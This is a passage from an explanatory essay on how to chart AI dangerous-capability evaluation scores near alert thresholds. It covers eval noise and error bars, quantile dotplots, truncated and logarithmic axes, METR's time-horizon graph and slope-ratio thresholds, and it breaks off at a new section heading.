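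Words can serve the same purpose, but their content matters. In the blood-test experiment, the blocks with labels such as "borderline high" did worse than the gradual colours, which had only small arrows marked "low" and "high". A patient who reads "borderline high" learns which category the result belongs to, but not whether to call a doctor. In a risk report, "above alert level, further review under way" would be more useful than "elevated", and an official could read it on a black-and-white printout.

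## Experiments on showing uncertainty near a threshold

A score near a threshold line could fall on the other side if the developer ran the test again or changed the questions. Experiments suggest that people without statistical training can use information about this uncertainty quite well, but that ordinary error bars often convey it poorly.

### What an error bar leaves out

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and a developer can measure it by running the test again. The questions are also only a sample of those the developer could have asked, and another equally good set might have been easier or harder. The paper calls this data noise. Repeating the same questions doesn't reduce it, but the developer can estimate it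 from how much the model's success varies between questions.

Both kinds of noise add to the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value. If the questions are independent and the model answers each one once, then

standard error² = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ) / n

where n is the number of questions and pᵢ is the model's chance of getting question i right. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reflects variation between runs, and the variance of pᵢ reflects the choice of questions.

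Suppose Models A and B both score 0.77 on 200 questions. Model A always gets the same 154 questions right, while Model B has a 77% chance on every question. Both scores have a standard error of about 0.03, but Model A's error comes from the choice of questions and Model B's from chance in its answers. If the developer runs the test ten times, Model A scores 0.77 every time. Model B's scores vary, and the standard error of their average falls to about 0.009. A chart with one dot per run would make Model A's score look certain, even though 200 new questions could easily have produced 0.74 or 0.80.

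The right error bar depends on what the threshold refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, US National Institute of Standards and Technology) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. If an alert line applies only to the fixed set, the error bar needs to show only the variation between runs. If the developer wants to know about the underlying ability, it should also include the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

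Error bars can also be too short when answers aren't independent. Ten attempts at one question provide less evidence than single attempts at ten questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that correct for this kind of clustering. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, the corrected standard errors can be more than three times as large as uncorrected ones.

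No formula based on the scores can account for doubt about whether the test measures the dangerous ability at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from academic research on language models. About half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. One benchmark meant to measure bias produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. Neither finding is specifically about tests for dangerous capabilities, and the 2025 review may have missed tests that companies released without peer review.

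Poor benchmark design can also undermine the error bar. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reports that 27% of the 445 benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using questions that were easy to get. The usual error-bar formula assumes a random sample, so its results are harder to interpret for these benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the examples in the test, which makes it hard to prove that a model can't do something dangerous.

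### A score of 0.77 and a line at 0.80

Suppose a model scores 0.77 against an alert line at 0.80, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval is 0.77 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.71 to 0.83. The interval includes the line, but this doesn't mean that the true score is equally likely to be on either side. If the error is roughly normal and every true score seemed equally plausible before the test (a flat prior), then

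P(true score > 0.80) = 1 − Φ((0.80 − 0.77) / 0.03) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%

If correcting for clusters tripled the standard error to 0.09, the probability would rise to about 37%. It would also be higher if the developer had reason from other tests to expect a better score. The 16% is the chance that the model's true score on this kind of question is above the line, and the chance that the model is dangerous could be much higher or lower.

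By the same calculation, a score just above a threshold can be weak evidence that the true score is above it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on virology, where the line is 0.80. If we assume that this score also had a standard error of 0.03, the chance that the true score was above the line would be about 63%.

Readers can't easily work out these probabilities from an error bar. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite earlier research in which people took every value inside an error bar to be equally likely. Someone who did this with the score of 0.77 would put the chance of being above the line at about 25%. The paper also cites a study in which even researchers and graduate students accepted, on average, more than half of a set of false statements about confidence intervals.

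Readers may instead use a yes-or-no rule. An official who wants stronger safeguards whenever a 95% interval touches the line will act once the chance of being above it reaches 2.5%. One who waits until the whole interval is above the line will act only at 97.5%. Both take the error bar into account, but they would make opposite decisions about the score of 0.77. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking* (2020) tested this all-or-nothing reading on researchers with statistical training. Their confidence in a result fell abruptly around the conventional cutoff for significance, but less abruptly when the chart added visual detail to the plain interval.

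### Why bars are a poor base for error bars

In 2012 the psychologists George Newman and Brian Scholl described a "within-the-bar bias". When a bar shows an average, people think values inside the bar are more likely to belong to the data than values equally far above its top. A similar bias also appears when people predict an outcome from an estimate.

*Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) reports three online experiments with a total of 240 people. In one, 96 people saw an estimate, such as a candidate's share in a poll, with its margin of error. A red dot marked a possible result 5, 10 or 15 points above or below the estimate. Participants said whether the actual result would be higher or lower than the dot, how confident they were and how likely the dot's value was. This task is close to judging whether a model's true score is above or below a threshold.

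Some people saw a bar with an error bar. Others saw a modified box plot, a "gradient plot" that fades out beyond the 95% interval, or a "violin plot" that is widest at the most likely values. People chose the more likely side in 83% of trials with bars, compared with 87% to 89% with the other displays. People who saw bars also rated dots inside the bar as more likely than dots above it. The other three displays, which are symmetrical around the estimate, produced no significant bias of this kind.

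On a threshold chart, the bias would probably make a model look safer. True scores of 0.74 and 0.80 are equally far from an estimate of 0.77, but only 0.74 is inside the bar, so readers would tend to think it more likely. A dot with an interval would avoid this bias, although the Cleveland and McGill ranking gives little reason to prefer the dot, since readers can judge both the dot and the end of the bar by position on a common scale.

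Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2018), in *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs*, found that the bias also affected medical judgements, that people better at reading graphs showed it most, and that dots reduced it. In *The Paradox of Certainty*, a later conference study, many people took the middle of a bar to be the average. They read dots more accurately, but the researchers warned that a dot alone may make a value look too certain.

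Moving the uncertainty into the text caused a worse problem. In Correll and Gleicher's experiment, 48 people read about the possible result in a line of text below a bar chart. Half also saw error bars, while the others had to get the margin of error from the text. People with error bars chose the more likely side in 92% of trials, but those without them did so in only 62%. They were also more confident, rating their certainty at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9. System cards that put both the threshold and the margin of error in a caption may cause the same problem.

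In the last experiment, 96 people compared two estimates, such as the support for two candidates. They picked the leader about 95% of the time, whichever display they saw. But bars made them slightly too sure when the difference wasn't statistically significant, with an average confidence of 4.42 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for the other displays. Correll and Gleicher concede that it's hard to tell how much such differences matter in practice, and they didn't test whether the displays changed what people would do.

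Labels may matter as much as the choice of display. Of 46 visualisation papers that showed averages, 22 had unlabelled error bars. An error bar can show a standard error, a 95% interval or the full range of results. For the score of 0.77, a bar showing one standard error reaches exactly to the line at 0.80, while a bar showing a 95% interval extends well past it.

### The average score and the next attempt

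Hofman and colleagues tested what happens when error bars show a different kind of uncertainty from the one readers have in mind. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know an average, while a 95% prediction interval shows where individual results are likely to fall. More data shrinks the confidence interval, because the standard error of an average is σ/√n, but it doesn't make individual results less variable.

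Participants imagined competing for 250 "Ice Dollars" by trying to slide a boulder further than an equally skilled opponent. A standard boulder slid 100 metres on average, and they could rent a special one that averaged 104. Individual slides varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Because each average came from 1,000 slides, the confidence intervals extended less than a metre either way, while the prediction intervals extended 30 metres.

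The researchers recruited 2,400 people online and analysed answers from the 1,743 who passed an attention check. People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered 80 Ice Dollars on average to rent it. Those who saw prediction intervals estimated 67% and offered 50. Both groups offered too much, since the better odds were worth only 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone maximising their expected winnings. Giving both intervals in the caption narrowed the gap but didn't close it, with average offers of 72 for confidence intervals and 54 for prediction intervals.

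A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two displays. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of individual slides, which reduced the average offer from 88 to 70. The other, an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder at a time, did about as well as prediction intervals.

A developer could create the same confusion with a precise average. Suppose a model takes a test 100 times, averaging 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs. The confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.76 to 0.78, entirely below an alert line at 0.80. But if the scores are roughly normal, about 31% of the runs score above the line. This matters if an attacker can keep trying until the model does well. The prediction interval, from about 0.65 to 0.89, would make the danger easier to see. A confidence interval is more useful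 for judging which of two models is better on average.

### Counting dots past the line

A quantile dotplot shows a range of possible values as a small number of equally likely dots. Kay, Kola and colleagues developed it in *When (ish) is My Bus* (2016) for predictions of when a bus will arrive. To draw 20 dots, a designer takes 20 evenly spaced probabilities (0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975). For each one, the designer finds the value that the outcome has that probability of falling below, then stacks the resulting dots along the axis. The same prediction always produces the same picture, which would not be true if the dots were drawn at random.

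For a score of 0.77 with a standard error of 0.03, the five highest of 20 dots are at about 0.793, 0.798, 0.805, 0.813 and 0.829. Three dots are above the line at 0.80, so the reader can count them and estimate a 15% chance that the true score is above it. With 50 dots, eight are above the line, which gives 16%. Each column of stacked dots should contain dots from only one side of the line, because a column centred on 0.80 could combine the dots at 0.798 and 0.805.

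Kay and colleagues asked 541 people, most of them users of a bus-tracking app, to estimate probabilities from several displays. Estimates from a plot with 20 dots were about 1.15 times as precise as those from a smooth curve. Estimates from 100 dots were no more precise than those from the curve, perhaps because people gave up counting. Even with 20 dots, the typical spread of estimates was about 11 percentage points when the true chance was 50%. An official might therefore still misjudge the 16% by several points, and printing the percentage next to the dots would help.

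### Decisions with money at stake

People can estimate a probability correctly and still make a poor choice. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) measured people's choices in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They had 408 online workers each decide 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop. Each person used one of ten displays and saw the outcome after every decision. Participants earned more by staying longer at an enjoyable activity, but lost money if they waited at the stop or missed the bus. Being too cautious therefore had a downside, as it does when a company delays a safe model.

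The researchers compared the average payoff of each choice with that of the best possible choice. By the end of the experiment, people with 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent. People with cumulative curves, which show the chance of still catching the bus at each arrival time, did nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public finds these curves confusing. People with ordinary intervals did worse than both groups.

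Written probabilities had mixed results. People who read that the bus had a 99% or 60% chance of arriving at a given time or later did almost as well as people shown 20 dots. Those who read an 85% chance did little better than people given no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single probability can't suit every situation, because people sometimes want to be almost certain of catching the bus and sometimes don't mind the risk.

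An official with a fixed alert line has a simpler problem than someone choosing when to leave for a bus. The official may need only the probability of being above that line, which a sentence can state, so a dotplot's advantage over a sentence could be smaller. Dots become more useful if the line might move, because readers can count from the new position.

The bus riders also had 40 chances to learn, and with the better displays their decisions improved by about 5 points over the experiment. A board that reviews a few models a year gets far less practice, and may never find out whether a model it approved could have helped an attacker. Developers could let board members practice with invented scores and outcomes before showing them a real chart.

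*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested eight displays, including intervals and quantile dotplots, and found that those producing the least biased estimates didn't produce the best decisions. Marking the average slightly biased both estimates and decisions, apparently because it drew attention away from the uncertainty. A trial of threshold charts should therefore measure what officials would decide as well as how they read the charts.

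### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

The bus experiment is good evidence that showing uncertainty doesn't simply confuse lay readers, and other trials support this. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc in which people had a budget for salting roads against ice. Those given probabilities made better decisions than those given only a forecast temperature, and even better decisions than those told which choice was best. Following that advice sometimes meant salting roads that didn't freeze, and these false alarms may have led people to stop trusting it. Safety officials could likewise stop trusting alerts if several in a row led to reviews that found nothing.

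These trials don't show whether uncertainty gives people an excuse to delay, because participants did best by making the right choice and had no reason to want a particular answer. A company that wants to release a model might emphasise the part of the interval below the threshold, and a critic the part above it.

The uncertainty itself doesn't favour waiting. Suppose stronger safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L if the true score is above the line. On average, adding them is worthwhile when

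P(true score > line) × L > C

At a probability of 16%, acting is worthwhile whenever the loss is more than about six times the cost of acting. For a severe enough harm, a score below the line can justify immediate action. Before running the test, developers could publish the probability at which they will act, which would make it harder to use uncertainty as an excuse.

This rule still treats the line as the point where harm begins, which benchmarks rarely justify. Developers have to state doubt about the test in words, and people seem able to take such a statement into account. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) showed people quantile dotplots with a statement of the forecaster's confidence, and people made more cautious decisions when that confidence was low. A developer could write next to the dots, for example, "We have low confidence that this test predicts success in a laboratory."

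## Axes and trends: experiments and documented misreadings

Position on a common scale comes first in the Cleveland and McGill ranking, but a reader who judges a bar's position perfectly will still get the wrong value if the developer drew the bar at the wrong height. Readers can also misinterpret correctly drawn bars, depending on where the axis starts and whether equal distances along it stand for equal amounts. Charts of progress over time are harder still to read, because readers also have to judge how fast a line is rising and where it will go next.

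### Bars that didn't match their numbers

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a livestream that included two faulty bar charts. One showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) describes how GPT-5's bar for 52.8% was taller than the 69.1% bar for o3, an earlier model. FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, pointed out that the 69.1% bar was the same height as one for 30.8%. The other chart, about deception, had a shorter bar for 50.0 than for 47.4.

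OpenAI's written announcement had correct versions of the charts, with GPT-5's deception rate at 16.5%, not 50.0%. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the livestream charts a "mega chart screwup". In the livestream's coding chart, the printed numbers were right but the bars were wrong, so viewers who relied on the bars would have got the comparison backwards. The deception chart would have misled viewers who relied on the numbers, because GPT-5's number was wrong, although its bar was correctly the shorter of the two.

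Printing a score next to its bar therefore lets readers notice when the two conflict, but not tell which is correct. These conflicts were also unusually large. If a developer drew a score of 68 as a bar reaching 72, with an alert line at 70, few readers would notice, and the mistake could matter more because the bar would wrongly cross the line. A simple program could check every bar against its label before publication.

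The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, blames such errors partly on time pressure and on the use of the same results for both marketing and risk assessment. It also lists faults that are common even in charts where every bar matches its number, including missing error bars, selective results and truncated axes.

### Starting the axis above zero

A truncated axis starts above zero, which makes the differences between values look larger. For the model that scored 62 on a virology test with an alert line at 70, the bar reaches 89% of the way to the line if the axis starts at 0, 60% if it starts at 50, and only 20% if it starts at 60. The bar stays below the line in every version, so truncation shouldn't affect judgements of whether the model has crossed it. But truncation makes the model look much further below the line, which is reassuring, and would make a model above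 the line look further above it, which is alarming.

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) measured this exaggeration in three online experiments. In the first, 40 people saw bar charts and line charts whose axes started at 0, 25% or 50%. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how different the first and last values were or how quickly the values were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36. Bars and lines gave similar results, although many guides to chart design treat truncation as a problem mainly for bars.

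Marking the truncation didn't help much either. The second experiment tested two designs that make truncation obvious, one with a visible break in the bars and axis and one with bars that fade out at the bottom. The 32 participants' ratings for these designs didn't differ significantly from those for ordinary truncated bars.

In the third experiment, 25 people typed in the first and last values before rating the change between them. They estimated its size about equally well at both levels of truncation but rated it as more severe when the axis started higher. A board member could likewise know that a model is eight points below an alert line and still misjudge how comfortable that margin is.

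Expertise doesn't remove the effect of a truncated axis either. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports that 83.5% of participants across five studies judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated, and that the effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it. Graph literacy didn't predict how strongly people were affected. PhD students in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities, but only when neither group had a warning.

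Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, found less harm from truncation when they asked for facts instead of impressions. They analysed answers from 122 people who saw pairs of bars and either compared or estimated the differences or ratios between them. Truncation barely affected which difference people thought was larger. About half of the estimates of a single difference were exactly right.

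Judgments of ratios were more vulnerable to truncation, because it can reverse which ratio looks larger. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on one test from 70% to 90% and on another from 55% to 70%. The first increase is larger in relative terms (28.6% against 27.3%). If the axis starts at 50, the first bar doubles in height, from 20 units to 40, while the second becomes four times as tall, from 5 units to 20. For these numbers, the order reverses whenever the axis starts above 10. When truncation reversed the order, participants were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to pick the larger percentage change. Truncation that preserved the order did no detectable harm to that comparison.

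These findings don't support a rule that every axis must start at zero. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of average global temperature that starts at 0°F, which makes decades of warming look like an almost level line. Witt writes in *Graph Construction* that an axis covering only the range of the data makes every effect look big, while one covering every possible value makes every effect look small. For a test on which recent models score between 90% and 96%, an axis from 0% to 100% could hide a real fall in the failure rate from 10% to 4%.

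A developer has to decide how large a difference must be to matter, and choose a scale on which a difference of that size looks important. It could base the decision on the margin of error or on the typical gain from one model to the next. It should then keep the same axis in every system card, because a change of axis could make a model seem to move away from a threshold.

Scientists also make mistakes with axes. Nature (2024) reported an analysis of research papers in which 88% had at least one bar chart, and 29% of those had a chart that distorted the data. The most common problems were axes that didn't start at zero and misused logarithmic scales. Papers with several authors were the most likely to contain distortions, so adding reviewers may not be enough to catch distortions in a system card.

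### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000, although the second step is ten times as large. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and very small and very large values can fit on one chart.

Many scientists find logarithmic axes hard to read. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of Ecological Society of America members that received 988 responses. Respondents answered questions about graphs with either two linear or two logarithmic axes. On the main measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones. The gap was much larger on some questions, such as one that 86% answered correctly with linear axes and 9% with logarithmic axes.

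Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2017) reported in an earlier presentation of the survey, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers*, that 98% to 99% of respondents could tell whether a population was rising or falling on either kind of scale. Respondents had trouble telling which of two populations changed more steeply and whether the change was speeding up. Readers of a logarithmic threshold chart may therefore see which side of a line a model is on but misjudge how fast it got there.

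Menge recalls in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* that ecologists' confidence with logarithms had no relationship to how well they understood them. A reviewer of an earlier draft misread an axis running from 1 to 100 metres as running from 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰ metres, and the journal rejected the paper partly for that reason. The survey didn't test graphs with only one logarithmic axis, though, and charts of AI progress usually show time on a linear horizontal axis.

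The COVID-19 pandemic prompted experiments on that kind of chart. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the growth in deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked which of two successive weeks had the larger increase. Their summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. Guessing between the two weeks would have produced about 50%. For a similar question about an invented disease, the paper's regression implies that about 92% would answer correctly with the linear scale and 10% with the logarithmic one.

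People who saw the logarithmic chart erred in a consistent direction, probably because they took a flattening curve to mean smaller increases. But the chart wasn't particularly good. A reader of the summary noted that the linear axis had a label every 10,000 deaths, while the logarithmic axis had none between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers had taken both charts from a popular website, and agreed that people might do better with a different design or different questions.

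Evidence that the scale changes policy views is much weaker. Romano and colleagues asked participants about closing businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks and paying a tax for masks. None of the answers differed significantly between the two groups in a direct comparison. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well people understood the graphs. Because the scale affected understanding, that adjustment can create misleading differences between groups that were comparable at the start.

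Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found no effect of chart scale on policy views. They assigned 2,500 Canadians to a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. Support for staying at home was almost the same in all three groups, as was the date when people expected to return to work. But 54% of participants already gave the policy the highest possible rating, and many had probably seen similar charts before. The experiment didn't test comprehension, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that people misread the logarithmic scale.

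A regulator looking at an unfamiliar AI risk may have a less settled opinion than Canadians had about the pandemic in April 2020, so the chart's scale could matter more. These experiments provide little evidence that it would.

### Guessing where a curve will go

People usually underestimate exponential growth, even when they have just lived through it. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%.

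A logarithmic axis can reduce this bias by turning the curve into a straight line that people can extend by eye. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to correct, while those from linear charts were too low. At faster rates, people underestimated growth with both scales. They did worst when a linear axis extended to 10,000 cases, which squashed the early growth along the bottom.

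This seems to conflict with the American experiment, in which the linear group made better predictions. Deaths reached 54,256 a week later, while predictions averaged 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the logarithmic one. But real growth was slowing, and both groups guessed too high. Hutzler and colleagues, by contrast, simulated growth that was still fast on day 30, and they explained logarithmic scales to participants beforehand. At the highest growth rates they simulated, a logarithmic axis did no better than a linear axis that fitted the early data closely. So a logarithmic chart may help people who know how to read it extend a steady trend, but mislead others about the size of recent changes.

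Describing growth as a doubling time can help too. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which some people were told that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days. These rates are almost the same, and the correct answer for both was nearly a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 with the daily rate and 256,000 with the doubling time, and the share of people who underestimated growth was 90% and 67% respectively. Doubling times were less helpful when people had to estimate the effect of slowing the growth, which 87% still underestimated. An official comparing policies that would slow AI development has to make this harder kind of estimate, and would be better off with the calculated result.

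### METR's time-horizon graph

The best-known chart of AI progress, made by the nonprofit evaluator METR, has a logarithmic axis and requires extrapolation. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, most of them in software. It then tests AI models on the same tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The chart plots these horizons against the models' release dates.

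Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. METR's original method fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the time horizon, p is one half and the left side of the equation is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes.

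That model wouldn't be reliable on every task shorter than 64 minutes. The same formula gives it a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a task of just over four hours. In January 2026, one of the graph's main authors at METR listed the assumption of such reliability among several common misreadings. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth handing over to AI. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people also misread it as how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks much faster. The horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

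The estimates are also much less precise than a dot on a graph suggests. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, about an 11-fold range. The METR researcher thought there was little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best, and that the long-run slope mattered more than any single value.

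METR updated its estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with six or seven months for the long-run trend METR described in January. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

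The table shows how high these values would sit on a linear axis from 0 to 30 hours and on a logarithmic axis from 1 minute to 100 hours.

| Time horizon | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (March 2025) | 3% | 47% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes (Opus 4.5) | 16% | 65% |
| Opus 4.5, lower end of interval | 6% | 54% |
| Opus 4.5, upper end of interval | 68% | 82% |
| 27 hours (November 2026) | 90% | 85% |

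On the logarithmic axis, which ends at 6,000 minutes, one hour sits at log(60) / log(6,000), or 47% of the full height. Someone who treated height as an amount would think the horizon had grown by about 80% in 20 months, when it had become 27 times as long. Only the linear axis shows the 27-fold increase directly, but on it the early models would all lie almost flat along the bottom, and Opus 4.5's interval would cover more than half the chart.

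On the linear axis, the curve also gets steeper even when the growth rate is constant. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a model at one hour gains about 12 minutes a month, while a model at 27 hours gains more than five hours a month, so the curve is 27 times steeper at the second point. On the logarithmic axis, the line stays straight and bends upwards only if the doubling time gets shorter.

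A logarithmic axis is also better for judging how soon a model will reach a threshold. Suppose a developer sets an alert line at 40 hours, roughly a working week. On a logarithmic axis ten centimetres tall, the line would be only 4.5 millimetres above the 27-hour model. On a linear axis of the same height from 0 to 50 hours, the gap would be 2.6 centimetres, which looks much safer. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, the model's successors would reach the line in about two months (3.6 × log2(40 / 27)). The logarithmic axis therefore gives the better warning if the trend continues. A developer could publish both versions and print the horizon and the projected date, so readers wouldn't have to work them out from the axis.

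The first and last rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks in between. The same model might have a longer horizon on one set of tasks than on the other. The graph should mark the change clearly and ideally show some models tested on both sets. Otherwise, readers will probably mistake a line joining the old and new results for a continuous record.

### Errors in the human times

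Some critics think the axis itself is unreliable. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people, with about three successful attempts per task, and recruited them mainly through its own network. METR paid them by the hour, although it added bonuses for speed. METR found that the engineers who maintained its own code were 5 to 18 times faster than these people. A five-hour horizon might therefore represent only an hour of an expert's time. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, because METR calculates them as if the human times were exact.

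Defenders reply that the slope matters more than the values. If every human time is too long by the same factor, correcting them would move the line down a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Witkin doubts that the errors are uniform, since an expert may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. For example, if METR's times were double the true time for one-hour tasks and four times the true time for 16-hour tasks, a rise from 1 hour to 16 hours would really be a rise from 30 minutes to 4 hours. That is three doublings instead of four, so each doubling would take a third longer.

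That correction would slow the trend considerably but not eliminate it. In METR's sensitivity analysis, adding random errors to the human times had little effect on the original result. The METR researcher thought that even errors related to task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks varied in length by a factor of about 10,000. But the researcher also relayed a colleague's concern that the times for most of the longer tasks were estimated, not measured. A consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Witkin goes too far in concluding that nothing can save the graph, but an official shouldn't read "27 hours" as 27 hours of a specialist's work.

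### Equal steps that aren't equally hard

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian asked whether equal distances on METR's axis stand for equal gains in ability. They reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Their fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI.

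Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph. A reader who judged the two jumps by their height would overestimate the first. The Cleveland and McGill ranking doesn't explain this error, because the reader would have judged both positions correctly.

The new method predicted held-out results better than METR's, but the largest corrections were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now far behind the frontier. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled and plotted their estimates of the models' underlying ability, the points almost matched METR's original graph. So METR's chart may represent general ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

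The same problem could occur at the other end of the axis. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should keep getting harder at the rate seen so far. Models could advance very quickly along the axis if difficulty levels off among tasks that take people several weeks, or seem to stall if it rises sharply. Either could happen just below a threshold, and readers extending the trend line would get no warning.

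### When the threshold is a slope

Some thresholds concern the pace of progress, so a developer can't draw them as a horizontal line. One of Anthropic's two criteria for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Its capability trend figure, which provides evidence on this criterion, plots a combined index of benchmark results against time. Readers have to compare the slope for recent models with the slope for earlier ones. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses this comparison as a slope ratio, the recent rate of increase divided by the earlier rate. A ratio of 1 means the index is rising at the same rate as before, and a ratio of 2 means it is rising twice as fast.

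*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a similar index. The index treats a model's benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this function to 1,324 results put 179 models on one scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so doubling the pace would mean about 1.1 units a year.

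Even the baseline is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If the recent rate were exactly 1.1, that uncertainty alone would allow a slope ratio anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4.

The choice of dates can make an even larger difference. The index scores GPT-4 at 1.60 in March 2023, GPT-4o at 1.77 in May 2024, o1 at 2.28 in December 2024 and GPT-5 at 2.65 in August 2025. If the earlier period ends with GPT-4o, progress speeds up from 0.15 units a year to 0.70, a slope ratio of 4.8. If it ends with o1, progress speeds up from 0.39 to 0.56, a ratio of 1.4. The same four scores can therefore give a ratio above or below 2, although each line joins just two models and is much cruder than a proper statistical fit.

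In METR's figures, the doubling time fell from six or seven months to 3.6 months. Slope on a logarithmic axis is inversely proportional to doubling time, so the later trend is 1.7 to 1.9 times as steep, just short of a doubling. However, the tasks also changed, which makes the comparison uncertain, and software time horizons may not speed up at the same rate as Anthropic's index.

Readers would struggle to see a slope ratio of 2 even if the lines were exact. Cleveland and McGill's 1985 ranking puts slope only fourth, and the angle of a line depends on the chart's proportions. If the earlier trend rises at 45 degrees, a trend twice as fast rises at about 63 degrees. If a taller chart shows the earlier trend at 75 degrees, the faster one rises at about 82 degrees, and the two are hard to tell apart. Readers can't work out the ratio by comparing the angles, because doubling the slope doesn't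 double the angle.

A printed ratio would avoid that problem, but wouldn't show which dates were used to calculate it. Developers could instead plot the slope ratio, with an interval, for each plausible dividing date and draw a line at 2. Officials could then make the familiar judgement of whether the ratio is above or below the line, and see whether the answer depends on the date. They would still need a separate argument about the cause, since extra computing power or a human discovery could speed up progress as much as automation could.

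## Experiments on displays of several measures at once

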